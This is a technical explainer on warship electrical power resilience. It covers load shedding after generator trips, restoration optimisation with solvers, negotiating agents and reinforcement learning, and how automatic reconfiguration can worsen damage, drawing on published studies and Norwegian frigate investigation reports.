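Older transfer switches move metal contacts, while the L3Harris switch uses silicon-controlled rectifiers, which are electronic switches with no moving parts. Engineers can program its transfer time from 4 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds. The company says it works more than ten times faster than the mechanical type, which implies that mechanical switches take at least 40 milliseconds. The fastest setting is not always best, because a brief voltage dip may pass without any need to switch, and if the fault is in the equipment itself, a transfer connects that fault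 to the healthy bus.

Equipment also has to tolerate the gap in power. The Department of Defense's *Electric Power, Alternating Current* (2008), a US standard since replaced by a later edition, includes a test in which equipment loses power for 70 milliseconds. The standard requires equipment to operate under some conditions but only to withstand others without failing. A computer might therefore come through the gap undamaged but need minutes to restart.

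The effect of a fault also depends on how the crew connected the generators before the hit. According to IEEE Electrification Magazine (2015), many ships run their generators in parallel on one network in peacetime, but under threat they split the network into two independent islands, each able to supply the vital equipment. Generators in parallel share every load, so if one trips, the others pick up its share at once, but a severe fault disturbs the whole network. When the network is split, one island can lose power while the other keeps running.

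### How long equipment can wait

Quality of service is a measure of how reliably a power system supplies its loads. *Implementing Quality of Service in shipboard power system design* (Doerry and Amy, 2011) starts from the fact that some loads can tolerate longer interruptions than others. The Naval Sea Systems Command guide sorts loads using two times. The reconfiguration time, *t*₁, is the longest the switchgear should take to reroute power without starting another generator. The generator start time, *t*₂, is the longest the slowest standby generator should take to come online.

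| Class | Longest interruption the load can tolerate |
|---|---|
| Uninterruptible | No longer than *t*₁ |
| Short-term interrupt | Longer than *t*₁, but no longer than *t*₂ |
| Long-term interrupt | Longer than *t*₂ |

With conventional breakers, *t*₁ is 1 to 2 seconds. For *t*₂, designers must allow for one failed attempt to start a gas turbine or diesel generator unless the first attempt has at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

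A load's class depends on what it does for the ship. A chilled water plant can stop for a few minutes if the water already in the pipes keeps the electronics cool enough. The guide also lets designers treat some propulsion power as long-term interrupt load, depending on the minimum speed the mission requires. When a generator trips in peacetime, the control system can drop the long-term interrupt loads, start the standby generator and then reconnect the loads without affecting the mission. Flight IIA destroyers usually have a standby generator available because, according to Orji and colleagues, at most two of the three generators normally run.

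The measure covers equipment failures and ordinary switching, but excludes battle damage, collisions, fires and flooding. The classes do not rank loads by importance. A fire pump might safely stop for two minutes on a normal day but be the most important motor on the ship after a hit. If the standby generator is also lost, the shortage may last for hours, and the crew need a priority list as well as a list of tolerable delays. Choosing which loads to restore is then an optimisation problem, and there is more time to solve it.

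### A generator trips

Two 60 Hz generators, each rated at 5 MVA (total electrical capacity) and 4 MW (the useful power it can deliver), share a 6 MW load equally. When one trips, the other is still producing 3 MW, but its load has doubled to 6 MW. The remaining generator's spinning rotor supplies the missing energy, so it slows down and the frequency falls.

The swing equation gives the rate of fall. Roncagliolo, Cepollini and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Modeling of Hybrid Shipboard Power Systems under Pulsed Power Load Operation*, use a version of it in their ship model. With the power in megawatts, it is

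d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ × (*G* − *L*) / (2 × *H* × *S*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, *G* the power the generator is producing, *L* the load and *S* the generator's rating in MVA. The inertia constant *H* is the energy in the rotor divided by that rating. Here *H* is 2 seconds, so the rotor holds 10 megajoules. Before the engine's governor has added any fuel,

d*f*/d*t* = 60 × (3 − 6) / (2 × 2 × 5) = −9 Hz per second.

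At that rate, the frequency reaches 57 Hz in a third of a second. If the generator's own protection trips it at that frequency, the ship blacks out.

The surviving generator can deliver no more than 4 MW, so the control system must shed at least 2 MW. Shedding 2 MW does not stop the frequency from falling, because the generator is still producing only 3 MW for a 4 MW load. If the shedding takes effect after 0.1 seconds, the frequency is 59.1 Hz and continues to drop at 3 Hz per second, reaching 57 Hz 0.8 seconds after it began to fall. This gives the governor about half a second more to increase the fuel than it would have without shedding. Shedding 3 MW would stop the fall immediately but would disconnect another megawatt of equipment.

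The trigger also affects how much time is left to shed load. A relay that waits for the frequency to fall to 58.5 Hz uses 0.17 seconds, half the time available. A controller that acts as soon as the failed generator's breaker opens saves most of that time, but it depends on a signal from a breaker that the hit may have damaged.

No person can approve this step in time. Someone watching for a light needs about a quarter of a second just to react to it, and an operator would also have to read the message and judge the proposal. A ten-second veto period would end long after the second generator had tripped. The crew can instead approve the load-shedding list beforehand, including which equipment is shed first and how the order changes between cruising and battle, and check afterwards that the system followed it.

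In a split plant, each generator carries 3 MW on its own island, so losing one doesn't change the other's frequency at first. The transfer switches then connect the dead island's vital equipment to the surviving generator, which has only 1 MW to spare. If they add 2 MW within a few milliseconds, the generator is overloaded and its frequency starts to fall. Designers have to plan the transfers and the load shedding together, or a transfer meant to keep equipment running could cause a blackout.

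### What stored energy adds

A battery able to deliver 3 MW almost instantly would hold the frequency near 60 Hz without any shedding. Delivering 3 MW for two seconds takes only 6 megajoules, but carrying the 2 MW excess for five minutes while a standby generator starts takes 600 megajoules, about 167 kilowatt-hours. Under the Naval Sea Systems Command guide, stored energy counts as reserve power only if it can last longer than the generator takes to start.

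Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Hybrid Controls of Energy Storage and Load Shedding*, simulated a controller that plans energy storage use and load shedding together. The simulated ship had four electrical zones, 43 loads, 45 MW of generating capacity, two batteries and two banks of supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but release it faster. Each battery and supercapacitor bank could deliver up to 10 MW. The generators could change their output by 1 MW per second, the batteries by 5 MW per second and the supercapacitors by 100 MW per second. At full power, a fully charged battery would last 100 seconds and a fully charged supercapacitor bank 20 seconds.

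Every half second, the controller used new readings to search for the best plan for the next 30 seconds, then carried out only the first half second of that plan. The team compared it with a program that planned the entire ten-minute mission in advance.

| Result | 30-second planner | Whole-mission planner |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for the mission | Under 400 seconds | 1,380 to 1,440 seconds |
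| Memory | 1.6 to 1.7 GB | 31 to 33 GB |

In a mission with rapidly changing loads, the 30-second planner came within 0.05 per cent of the whole-mission planner on total load served, weighted by importance. Its short horizon was a disadvantage in another scenario. The whole-mission planner shed a large amount of load at 314 seconds to save energy for later, but the 30-second planner kept that load running, nearly emptied its energy stores and had to make large cuts at 385 seconds.

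Vu and colleagues call the controller suitable for real-time use because every search finished within half a second. That is fast enough to manage a shortage over several minutes, but too slow for the generator trip in the worked example, where the frequency would already have fallen by 4.5 Hz. A simple, fast relay would still have to shed load first, and the optimiser would adjust the loads afterwards. The simulation also assumed that the cables could carry power wherever the plan sent it, which is doubtful after a missile hit. The team left cable limits and tests on real-time simulators to future work.

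### Pulsed loads

Radars and laser weapons can draw large amounts of power in short bursts. *Load Integration, Including Radar and Advanced Weapons* (Hebner, Ouroua and colleagues) describes some pulsed loads of several megawatts. Each burst affects the generators like a smaller version of the trip above. If a 1 MW pulse starts while both generators in the example are running, the frequency falls at 1.5 Hz per second, which is a drop of 0.3 Hz, or 0.5 per cent, in 0.2 seconds.

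Roncagliolo and colleagues applied that 0.5 per cent limit in their 2026 simulation of a pulsed load on a 1,000-volt direct-current network. A battery supplied the sudden part of each pulse, and the ship's four diesel generators gradually took over through a converter. The frequency varied by 0.40 per cent with the original pulse and by 0.79 per cent, above the limit, at twice the power, although Roncagliolo and colleagues mention a breach in the text only at three and four times the power. The battery and generators stayed within their ratings throughout, so the ship could have enough power for its laser and still fail the standard.

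Pulsed loads also complicate shedding. Blocking the next pulse can quickly save a megawatt without switching anything off, but the crew may need the weapon at that moment.

### Direct current

Direct current suits batteries and many pulsed loads, which would otherwise need extra conversion equipment. A direct-current network has no frequency, so a shortage shows up as falling voltage, and the network has much less stored energy to draw on in the first moments. The capacitors in the 2026 model total about 105 millifarads and store roughly 52 kilojoules at 1,000 volts, compared with 10 megajoules in the rotor of the earlier example. If nothing else responded, a 1 MW shortage would lower the voltage by 5 per cent in about 5 milliseconds. The electronic converters therefore have to respond much faster than an engine governor.

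Direct-current faults are also harder to interrupt, because the current lacks the two zero crossings per cycle that help a breaker put out the arc between its contacts in an alternating-current system. Converters can also limit the fault current so tightly that a relay set to detect a large surge does not trip.

Some ships already use parts of this technology. *A Review of DC Shipboard Microgrids* compares commercial direct-current ships in service. The Zumwalt class has a zonal system built around electronic power converters. Its supplier, Leonardo DRS, says in *Integrated Fight Through Power* that the ship can respond to casualties in a split second, but this is a sales claim, not a trial result.

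*A Preliminary Assessment of Shipboard Power System Architectures for LVDC Integration* (Roncagliolo, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2025) compared three layouts on paper. In a radial layout, each load branches off a main switchboard. Technology readiness is rated from 1 to 9, with 9 for proven equipment.

| Layout | Weight (tonnes) | Volume (m³) | Average outage (hours a year) | Technology readiness |
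|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating current, radial, with a direct-current section | 748 | 589 | 1.19 | 7 |
| Direct current, radial | 771 | 733 | 0.51 | 6 |
| Direct current, zonal | 762 | 612 | 0.32 | 5 |

Nearly all of the improvement in outages came from propulsion, where downtime fell from 3.3 hours a year in the alternating-current layout to 0.7 in the zonal one. Ordinary ship's loads did very slightly worse. The calculation covers faults from ageing equipment, not several cables cut at once, so it is little help in judging which layout would best survive a missile. None of the three layouts yet has a full selectivity analysis, or settled rules for doing one, so it is not yet known whether the right breaker would open first.

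## Choosing how to restore power

After the relays have isolated the faults and load shedding has steadied the surviving generators, much undamaged equipment may still have no power. Its usual cable may be destroyed, or the control system may have disconnected it to prevent a blackout. Restoration means finding other routes for power and deciding which equipment gets it. This takes seconds or minutes, so a program has time to compare plans, and a person may have time to read the chosen plan before any switch moves.

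### What the program has to solve

Load shedding involves one kind of choice, which equipment to run. Restoration adds a second, which route the power takes. The program still tries to make the sum of *wᵢxᵢ* as large as possible, with *xᵢ* again 1 for a load that is on and 0 for one that is off, but it now does so by choosing switch positions. It has to respect several limits:

- In each connected part of the network, the loads and cable losses must not exceed what the generators there can deliver.
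- No cable may carry more than its rated current, and a destroyed cable carries none.
- A load can run only if closed switches link it to a live generator. In a zonal layout, vital equipment connects to the port bus or the starboard bus, but not to both at once.
- Loads that depend on others need a rule of their own. For example, *x*(radar) ≤ *x*(chilled water) rules out running the radar with the chilled water plant off.

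Each switch has two positions, so 20 switches have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. A program that checked a thousand configurations a second would take about 17 minutes to try them all. With 30 switches, it would take about 12 days. Most configurations are useless because they overload something or leave a vital load without power, but the program needs a way to rule them out without checking each one.

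### An example with 5 megawatts

Suppose the surviving generators can deliver 5 MW and five loads are waiting. The radar needs chilled water.

| Load | Power (MW) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 2.5 | 10 |
| Fire pumps | 1 | 8 |
| Propulsion | 3 | 7 |
| Chilled water | 1 | 6 |
| Living services | 1 | 1 |

Running everything would take 8.5 MW. Five loads have only 32 on-off combinations, few enough to check by hand. These are the main contenders:

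| Plan | Power (MW) | Total with radar at 10 | Total with radar at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, fire pumps, chilled water | 4.5 | 24 | 18 |
| Propulsion, fire pumps, chilled water | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| Radar, chilled water, living services | 4.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Propulsion, fire pumps, living services | 5 | 16 | 16 |

The best plan runs the radar, pumps and chilled water. It leaves half a megawatt unused because both remaining loads need more than that. If the captain cuts the radar's weight to 4, propulsion replaces the radar in the best plan. The two plans tie at a radar weight of 7, when each totals 21.

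The damage is identical in both cases, so the choice depends on the captain's priorities. A captain who expects another missile needs the radar, while one whose ship is drifting towards the shore needs propulsion. The DC-ARM supervisory system of 2001 offered a coarse version of this choice, between saving the ship and keeping it able to fight.

Weights can also produce a plan that few captains would accept on a burning ship. With 4 MW available instead of 5, the plan with the highest total, 16, powers the radar and chilled water but leaves the fire pumps off. An engineer can prevent this by making the pumps a requirement instead of giving them a high weight. The radar then has to stay off, because the radar, chilled water and pumps together need 4.5 MW.

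Cable limits matter just as much. Suppose all 5 MW is available, but the radar and the chilled water plant, which together need 3.5 MW, depend on a single surviving cable rated at 3 MW. The radar cannot run, so the propulsion plan ranks higher whatever weight the captain gives the radar.

The result also depends on how a weight is defined. In the example, each weight is the value of the whole load. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Optimization Method for Reconfiguration of AC/DC Microgrids in All-Electric Ships*, multiply each weight by the load's power, so the weight is a value per megawatt. With the radar at 8, the radar plan wins by 22 to 21 under the first definition, but the propulsion plan wins by 35 to 34 under the second. A captain setting priorities on a screen would need to know which definition the program uses.

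### The order of switching

Even when the final configuration is good, the switch to it can fail. Suppose propulsion and living services are drawing 4 MW when the captain selects the radar plan. If the program connects the new loads before it disconnects the old ones, demand rises to 8.5 MW and the generators may trip.

Starting surges also make the order of restoration matter. Suppose the pumps are two 0.5 MW motors, the chilled water plant is one 1 MW motor, and each motor briefly draws three times its running power when it starts. If the program starts the pumps, then the chilled water plant, then the radar, demand briefly reaches 4 MW when the chilled water motor starts, and its highest level is the final 4.5 MW with the radar on. If the pumps start last instead, the second one starts while the other loads are drawing 4 MW. Demand then reaches 5.5 MW and overloads the generators, even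 though both sequences end with the same switches closed.

Dependencies restrict the order too. The radar needs chilled water first, and on ships like Stark, where the fire main also cools the air conditioning, the pumps may have to be restored before both. If 20 switches each have to move once, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far more than the number of configurations.

### Fixed rules

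A rule-based system can work down a list of loads, connecting each one that fits within the available power and skipping those that do not. This takes almost no computing time, and an engineer can read the list and predict which loads will be connected for any amount of power.

A priority list can serve loads with a lower total weight than the generators allow. If only 3 MW remains and the captain raises propulsion's weight to 11, the highest of any load, the list connects propulsion and stops, for a total of 11. An optimiser leaves propulsion off and runs the pumps, chilled water and living services, for a total of 15. The optimiser can drop the highest-weighted load if others add up to more, while the list treats the weights as a strict ranking. If the captain put propulsion first because the ship is about to run aground, the list makes the right choice.

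Rules also cover only the damage their designers thought of. If the list assumes that the chilled water plant draws from the port bus, and both the port bus and the switch to the starboard bus have failed, the system can handle that case only if its designers wrote a rule for it.

### Mathematical programming

A mathematical programming solver searches a model of the network for the best plan. It can rule out groups of plans without examining each one. For example, if the upper limit on the total for plans with the radar off is lower than the total of a plan already found, the solver can skip all the radar-off plans. After new damage, the program marks the failed cables in the model and solves it again.

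An optimiser can also respect a strict ranking if engineers choose the weights carefully. In *Resilience Control of DC Shipboard Power Systems* (2018), Li, Liu and colleagues sorted the 26 loads of a simulated ship into four levels and gave each load a weight of 729, 81, 9 or 1, depending on its level. The top level had two loads and the others had eight each, so a single top-level load outweighed all 24 lower loads combined, whose weights totalled 8 × (81 + 9 + 1) = 728.

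Their method first decides which loads to connect, then keeps those loads connected while it adjusts how much power each one receives. The equations for power flow multiply voltages together, so a solver can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Li and colleagues replaced the equations with a looser version that avoids this problem. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the looser version gives the best plan when no cable is at its limit. When a cable is at its limit, a correction step finds a workable plan that may not be the best.

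The test ship had four generators on a ring, 38 connection points and 55 lines. When two generators were disconnected, removing half the generating capacity, the program switched off three loads, all from the lowest level. The remaining loads received 68 per cent of their full power, weighted by importance.

For seven combinations of failed lines, the program took between 1.42 and 10.46 seconds on a laptop. A solver working on the original equations found equally good plans but took 13.00 to 52.90 seconds. Another solver, given the same damage and model, was about as fast as the program in most cases but usually got stuck on a worse plan. In one case with three failed lines, every load could have stayed connected, but this solver's plan scored only 0.537 out of 1. Switching off every load below the top priority level would have scored 0.667, so the plan must have disconnected at least one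 of the two most important loads.

A separate program can catch overloads by recalculating the power flow for the finished plan, which is much quicker than searching for a plan. This check would not have caught the error, because a plan that needlessly disconnects vital equipment can still stay within every limit. Comparing the plan with a simple rule-based one might have revealed the error.

Li and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether the network stays stable after the switching and in what order the switches should move. A crew would need both answers to carry out the plan safely.

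### Faster searches that may miss the best plan

Heuristic searches save time but don't guarantee the best plan. Xu and colleagues tested one on a simulated ship with six zones, two generators of 8 and 4 MW, and 36 loads in three ranks of 12. The loads alone can be switched on or off in 2³⁶ combinations, about 69 billion. Searching one rank at a time cuts this to 3 × 2¹², or 12,288. Within a rank, the program starts with a set of random plans, copies switch settings from good plans into poorer ones and makes occasional random changes.

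After faults cut off part of the port bus, an exact solver restored 9.5 MW. The heuristic matched that in its best run, but averaged 9.33 MW and restored only 9.0 MW in its worst, a shortfall that could leave a fire pump without power. Because the search is random, the same damage can lead to different plans, so engineers testing it need many runs of each case, or a fixed sequence of random numbers that makes every run repeatable.

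Xu and colleagues also placed two and then three faults at every possible position. The ship could always supply its vital loads with two faults, but with three it fell short in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Faults near the main generator did the most harm. In the worst cases, no search method could have restored full supply to the vital loads, because the power had no remaining route.

### Software agents that negotiate

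In a multi-agent system, each zone has its own program, or agent, which holds data on that zone's loads and switches and exchanges messages with neighbouring agents. Suppose the forward zone needs 1 MW for fire pumps and the aft zone has 0.6 MW to spare. The forward agent sends a request that includes the pumps' priority weight. The aft agent offers its spare power and, if the pumps have a higher priority than the aft zone's living services, switches off enough of those services to supply the other 0.4 MW.

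This arrangement has no central computer that one hit could destroy, and a zone cut off from the rest can continue to manage itself. But each agent has data on only part of the ship, so the agents may produce a worse plan than a central solver would. If messages arrive late, the after zone might allocate the same 0.6 MW to two neighbours. Engineers have to test the negotiation with messages lost, delayed and out of order, and with different kinds of damage.

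Li and colleagues trace this approach in ship research back to at least 2005. In *Distributed Reconfiguration of a Hybrid Shipboard Power System*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues divide the work between reconfiguring individual zones and reconfiguring the whole ship. A division like this could let a zone reroute its own power first and involve the rest of the ship only if that does not provide enough.

### Learned policies

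Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation. The program tries an action, such as closing a breaker, and receives a reward that depends on the result. Over many attempts, it adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Training can take a long time, but the finished policy runs quickly. Because the program acts one step at a time, it can learn the order of switching as well as the final configuration.

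*Dynamic reconfiguration of shipboard power systems using reinforcement learning* (2013) is an early example for ships. It used Q-learning, which in its basic form stores an estimated value for every action in every situation. For 20 switches, a table with one row per configuration and one column per switch has about 21 million entries, even without any information about the damage. Newer methods replace the table with a neural network that estimates the values.

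*Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (Anam, Vu and Zhang, 2024) describes a policy trained on a simulated direct-current ship with four zones, four gas turbine generators and eight energy stores. The paper compares the policy with a conventional optimisation method on the simulated ship and on a standard land network.

| Network | Learned policy (s) | Optimisation (s) |
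|---|---|---|
| Ship, 12 connection points | 1.43 | 7.12 |
| Land, 30 connection points | 1.91 | 15.2 |

The learned policy was about five times as fast on the ship, but the optimiser served slightly more load. The times exclude the policy's training, which took 450,000 simulated episodes for the ship. Its speed advantage may also come partly from the choice of optimiser, since Li and colleagues' solver took 1.42 seconds in its fastest case on a ship with more connection points. The computers and problems differed, so the two results do not show which approach is faster in general.

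More importantly for a damaged ship, the policy of Anam and colleagues prepares the network before damage occurs and does not restore power afterwards. It sets how much power each load receives, how much the stores charge or discharge, and how much each generator produces, but it does not choose switch positions. Each power converter has its own probability of failing, between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent, and training aims to reduce the average loss of load in the worst scenarios. The published method does not describe one blast destroying several neighbouring converters, as a missile would.

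The policy served the ship's critical loads first, as intended, and cut all the non-critical ones. On the land network, it supplied some less important loads while critical ones did not get enough power, because a line on the route to them had reached its limit. Anam and colleagues argue that learned policies adapt better to uncertain conditions, but their comparison measures computing time and load served, and does not test the policies on damage unlike any in their training.

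The more detailed results on switching come from power networks on land. In *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Load Restoration*, Vu, Vu and colleagues (2023) divided three standard test networks into areas and trained one agent per area. The agents opened or closed breakers step by step after a blackout.

| Network | Agents | Time (s) | Load restored, as a share of available generation |
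|---|---|---|---|
| 13 nodes | 2 | 0.30 | 98.58% |
| 123 nodes, 26 breakers | 5 | 1.00 | 96.04% |
| 8,500 nodes, 77 breakers | 10 | 2.26 | 86.96% |

On the largest network, a single agent took 12.27 seconds and restored only 64.71 per cent, so dividing the work helped. Vu and colleagues compared their agents only with other learned agents, so their results don't show how much an exact solver would have restored.

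These agents would handle unfamiliar damage poorly. Their only input is which breakers in their own area are open or closed. If a generator were lost, that input would not change, so the agents would propose the same plan even though less power was available. Vu and colleagues also acknowledge that the trained model cannot be used once engineers add breakers, because its inputs and outputs are fixed. A policy for a warship would need inputs showing which generators and cables had survived, and training on many patterns of damage.

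### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Quality of the plan | Unforeseen damage | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost immediate | May leave usable power idle | Fail where no rule fits | Easy: engineers can read every rule |
| Mathematical programming | 1.42 to 10.46 seconds in Li and colleagues' ship tests | Best for the model, if the solver does not get stuck | Recalculates for any damage entered in the model | Quick to check a plan against the limits, harder to confirm that it is the best |
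| Negotiating agents | Depends on how many messages they exchange | May fall short, because each sees only part of the ship | Isolated zones can keep working | Hard: message delays multiply the cases to test |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.43 seconds in Anam and colleagues' ship test, after long training | Slightly worse than the optimiser in that test | Uncertain outside the training cases | Hard: engineers rely on tests and filters |

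None of the ship studies gives a strong reason to choose a learned policy over a mathematical programming solver when a few seconds are available. The solver handles new damage without retraining, and engineers can inspect the limits written into it. Learning looks more useful for finding a switching order, or for networks too large to solve in time. A ship could combine the methods, with fixed rules restoring the few highest-priority loads immediately and a solver improving the plan afterwards.

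### Keeping a learned policy within limits

The simplest way to teach a policy about limits is to subtract points when it breaks them. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025), a study of land networks, uses a reward of this form:

reward = *α* × (increase in weighted power) − *β* × (losses) − *λ* × (size of the violations)

The multipliers *α*, *β* and *λ* set how much each part counts. *λ* is hard to choose because a value that works for one set of priorities can fail when the priorities change. Take the 5 MW example with the radar at 10, ignore losses, and subtract *λ* points for each megawatt of overload. The best safe plan scores 24. Adding propulsion raises the total to 31 but overloads the generators by 2.5 MW. If *λ* is 2, the overloaded plan scores 31 − 5 = 26, so training favours it. If *λ* is 3, it scores 23.5, and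 training favours the safe plan. But if the captain then raises propulsion's weight from 7 to 9, the overloaded plan scores 25.5, which is again higher than the safe plan's 24.

In safe reinforcement learning, the program maximises the expected reward subject to constraints that are kept separate from the reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes constraints that apply at every moment from those that apply to a total or an average. An average limit of 5 MW would allow 6 MW for ten seconds and then 4 MW for the next ten, but a generator might trip during the first ten. Most limits in a power system therefore have to apply at every moment.

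They also separate soft methods from hard ones. The most common soft method, Lagrangian relaxation, adjusts *λ* during training, raising it while the policy continues to break the limit. This avoids guessing a value, but the finished policy can still overstep the limit slightly. Hard methods put a filter between the policy and the equipment. There are several types:

- A mask removes forbidden actions from the list before the policy picks one.
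- A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions using rules that engineers work out in advance.
- A projection or safety layer changes an unsafe action into a nearby safe one, often by solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

Masks suit breakers, which have no halfway position. Projection suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as a generator's output.

In the example, only 0.5 MW remains once the radar, pumps and chilled water are running, so a mask would remove both propulsion and living services from the list. With several agents, the filter has to check their actions together. If 1.5 MW is free and two zones each try to connect a 1 MW load, either load is safe alone, but together they need 2 MW. Vu and colleagues chose one agent at random, removed its preferred action and let the agents choose again, repeating this until the combination was safe.

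Without their mask, the five agents on the 123-node network never learned a usable policy. But the paper is inconsistent about whether the mask still runs after training. In the description of the method, the trained agents run without it, but according to the conclusion, it guarantees the limits in testing as well. This matters on a ship because a mask that runs only in training cannot stop an unsafe command during a fire.

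Even a filter that runs all the time depends on its model of the ship. If the model shows 5 MW available but generator damage has cut the real figure to 4 MW, the filter will approve the 4.5 MW radar plan and overload the remaining supply. Su and colleagues warn that hard methods can fail in this way when the model does not match the real network. They also note that the standard safety layer assumes the policy breaks at most one limit at a time. A missile hit can push a cable, a generator and a voltage to their limits at the same time.

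A filter that checks electrical limits can also pass a bad plan, such as one that leaves everything switched off. Su and colleagues recommend adding outside checks, wider safety margins and fallback mechanisms, such as a simple controller that takes over when the learned one produces an unsafe plan.

Recent results on land suggest that learned controllers can keep violations of operating limits small. The dissertation *Resilience Enhancement of Post-Disaster Power Distribution Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a learned controller with a greedy one, which always takes the step that looks best at that moment. With enough power available, the learned controller scored 0.94 for restoring important loads, against 0.80 for the greedy one. Its score for breaking limits was about 0.009, while the greedy controller's ranged from 0.388 to 0.667. The learned controller still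 broke limits slightly, and a greedy controller that breaks them so badly is a weak baseline. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Frequency and Voltage-Constrained Networked Microgrid Restoration*, by Selim, Zhao and colleagues, includes explicit limits on voltage and frequency during the restart of small land networks after a blackout, which is closer to what a ship would need.

### Ship research and hardware in 2025 and 2026

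No public result from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a learned policy restoring power on a ship or on full-scale ship equipment. Researchers studying battle-damaged ships have begun to plan restoration around the missions still ahead rather than only the loads waiting for power at that moment, but so far only in models and simulations.

The usual step between simulation and a ship is a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real equipment to a computer simulating the rest of the ship in real time. Often the only real equipment is the controller, so the test doesn't send megawatts through real cables, but it can expose delays and faulty signals that an ordinary simulation leaves out. A project summary from the Nuclear Energy University Program (April 2026) describes plans for such a test. The project combines small reactors, batteries and heat storage on electric ships, with multi-agent reinforcement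 learning as part of the control system. It concerns the general running of the ship's power supply, not recovery from a hit.

Other parts of ship power control have progressed further. *A Stability Aimed PMS for Shipboard Zonal DC Microgrids* reports tests of a power management system on real controller hardware. The system checks whether connecting a large load would make the network unstable and, if so, adjusts the electronic converters first. It addresses the stability problem that Li and colleagues left open, using a calculation that engineers can inspect rather than a learned policy. By 2026, researchers had also used real-time hardware-in-the-loop simulation to test learned controllers that steady a ship's voltage.

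Anam and colleagues cite a 2024 paper as an example of agents learning the best sequence for switching circuit breakers. Its title describes a hardware-in-the-loop platform for studying ship control systems during communication problems and cyber attacks. If the agents ran on that platform, this would be the closest thing to a hardware test of learned restoration for ships, though a much weaker test than a trial with damaged cables. Elsewhere in the power industry, according to Su and colleagues, training on real equipment is rare and mostly limited to low-risk uses such as managing energy in buildings.

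## How automatic reconfiguration can make damage worse

A program that reroutes power or water relies on a record of which cables, pipes and machines are undamaged. After a hit, that record is often partly wrong because sensors fail and people misreport damage. The program can then send current into a flooded cable, shut the valve that supplies a hose, or stop a pump the crew need. The control system itself can also fail, sometimes all at once. Three cases show how this happens: the cruiser USS Yorktown in 1997, the Royal Navy's Type 45 destroyers, and the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad in 2018. All three involved conventional control systems, and the published accounts do not describe any of them as an AI failure.

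### A broken cable recorded as healthy

The optimiser that Li and colleagues designed takes the state of each line as a fixed input, 1 if the line is healthy and 0 if it has failed. In the 5 MW example, the best plan ran the radar, the fire pumps and the chilled water plant, for a total of 24. Suppose the hit has broken the cable to the chilled water plant, but the input for that line is still 1. The optimiser chooses the same plan, and the outcome depends on how the cable broke.

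| State of the cable | What happens when its breaker closes | Loads still running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, as recorded | The plant starts and can cool the radar | Radar, fire pumps, chilled water | 24 |
| Cut, with dry ends | Nothing, so the radar has no cooling | Fire pumps | 8 |
| Cut and touching the hull | A short circuit, which the nearest breaker clears | Fire pumps | 8 |
| Cut and touching the hull, with the nearest breaker stuck | A breaker further up opens and cuts off the whole switchboard, including the pumps | None | 0 |

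With a correct record, the program would have run propulsion, the fire pumps and living services, for a total of 16.

The totals leave out the worst result, a new fire or an electrocuted sailor. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS 'Helge Ingstad'* (2021) describes a crew member in the after generator room who saw sparks coming from cables in several places and judged it too dangerous to go near them. He also saw water spouting behind a load centre, a switchboard that feeds important equipment, and asked the control room to isolate it. Isolating it stopped one of the steering pumps, but each rudder still had another.

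A program could also repeat its mistake. If the breaker trips and the record still shows a 1, the solver produces the same plan and closes the breaker again. Power companies on land often reclose a breaker automatically because many faults on overhead lines clear themselves, as when a branch falls away, but a cable that a missile has cut will not repair itself. A safer rule is to change the record to 0 after one failed attempt and lock the breaker open until somebody inspects the cable. The solver would then produce the plan worth 16 instead.

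Testing the cable first is better still. An insulation test applies a voltage from a source that can supply only a tiny current, then measures how much leaks away. If 500 volts drives 0.1 milliamps through the insulation, the resistance is 5 million ohms. If the same voltage drives 50 milliamps through a wet cable, the resistance is only 10,000 ohms, and the breaker should stay open. A cleanly cut cable with dry ends leaks nothing and passes this test, so the program also needs a continuity test, which checks that a signal sent into one end comes out at the other. Both results can go out of date within a minute if water is rising, so the program must run both tests immediately before switching.

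Sometimes there is no time or equipment to test the cable. If the cable has probability *q* of being healthy, and a failure would leave only the pumps running, the radar plan's expected total is 24*q* + 8(1 − *q*). This exceeds the safe plan's 16 only when *q* is above one half. If a failure would also stop the pumps, *q* must be above two thirds. Neither threshold includes the risk of fire, so a cautious designer would set it higher.

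The record of a ship's working equipment can be wrong before any weapon hits. In August 2022, Helge Ingstad's sister ship Thor Heyerdahl was docking when a mooring rope entered its bow thruster, and the ship lost propulsion and power for a while. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on incident with HNoMS Thor Heyerdahl with loss of power supply* (2023), several known faults directly affected what followed. The Navy had no way to assess a ship's overall technical condition, so a captain could not in practice work out the combined effect of several seemingly minor faults. A restoration program that assumes everything worked before the hit would also miss that effect.

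### Cutting off a hose team or a vital pump

A fire main controller that uses flow balance to detect breaks can misclassify a hose as a leak. Suppose a team opens a hydrant that has no sensor and nobody logs it. The controller detects a few hundred litres a minute of unexplained flow, classifies it as a broken pipe, and closes the valves on either side. The team's hose loses water a few metres from the fire. The unexplained flow also stops, so the control room readings look as they would if the controller had isolated a real leak.

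The size of the flow can help a controller distinguish a severed main, which can pass thousands of litres a minute, from a hose, which uses a few hundred. The controller could close valves immediately for a large loss but require crew confirmation for a small one, which can usually wait. Sensors on hydrants would also help, as long as they survive.

Load shedding can also cut off water to the fire hoses by stopping the fire pump. The control system can prevent this by taking the pump off the shedding list whenever a hydrant or sprinkler is open.

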